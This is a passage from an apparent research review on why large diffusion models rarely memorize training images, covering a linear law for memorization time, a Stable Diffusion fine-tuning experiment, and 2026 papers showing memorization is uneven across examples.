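Marion and Wu consider the question of why large diffusion models don't memorize "largely resolved". Their explanation is that memorization time grows with the dataset, so at practical dataset sizes it exceeds any reasonable training budget. They call this a conjecture for most practical setups, and their largest dataset has 16,384 images.

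The linear law makes the conjecture reasonable for a model trained once on a very large and varied collection, but doesn't prove it, because a network without enough capacity to memorize would also produce no copies within the training budget. The constant in the law also varies widely between models. In the parity experiments with 4,096 images, the diffusion model reached memorization after about 29,000 presentations of each image, and the autoregressive model after about 420. Larger networks memorize sooner. If the time to memorization is proportional to D divided by width, as Bonnaire and colleagues found over a fourfold range of widths, a developer who increases width and dataset size in the same proportion gains no extra training steps before memorization.

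Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, is an exception. Favero and colleagues used a single graphics card to fine-tune Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, on 8,192 captioned images in batches of 16. After 8,192 steps, when each image had been used 16 times, the output was about as varied as the dataset. After 262,144 steps, when each image had been used 512 times, the average similarity to the nearest training image had doubled and some of the generated pictures were copies.

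Models trained on large collections can also copy some images. Bonnaire and colleagues cite earlier studies in which Stable Diffusion and DALL·E reproduced part of their training data. A single memorization time for a whole dataset does not account for such cases. By the kernel argument, an image appearing 100 times in the training set has 100 times the weight, so a model might memorize it about 100 times sooner.

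Several 2026 papers find that memorization is uneven across training examples even without exact duplicates. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that memorization depends on how densely the training data cover the region around each example. *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (2026) derives separate generalization and memorization times for common and rare classes. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) trains on strings from an artificial grammar and finds that the most typical training strings appear in the output first. The model also memorizes fragments before it reproduces any complete string. The linear law can therefore support the claim that practical models stop training before they copy most of their data, but they may still copy some examples before that point.
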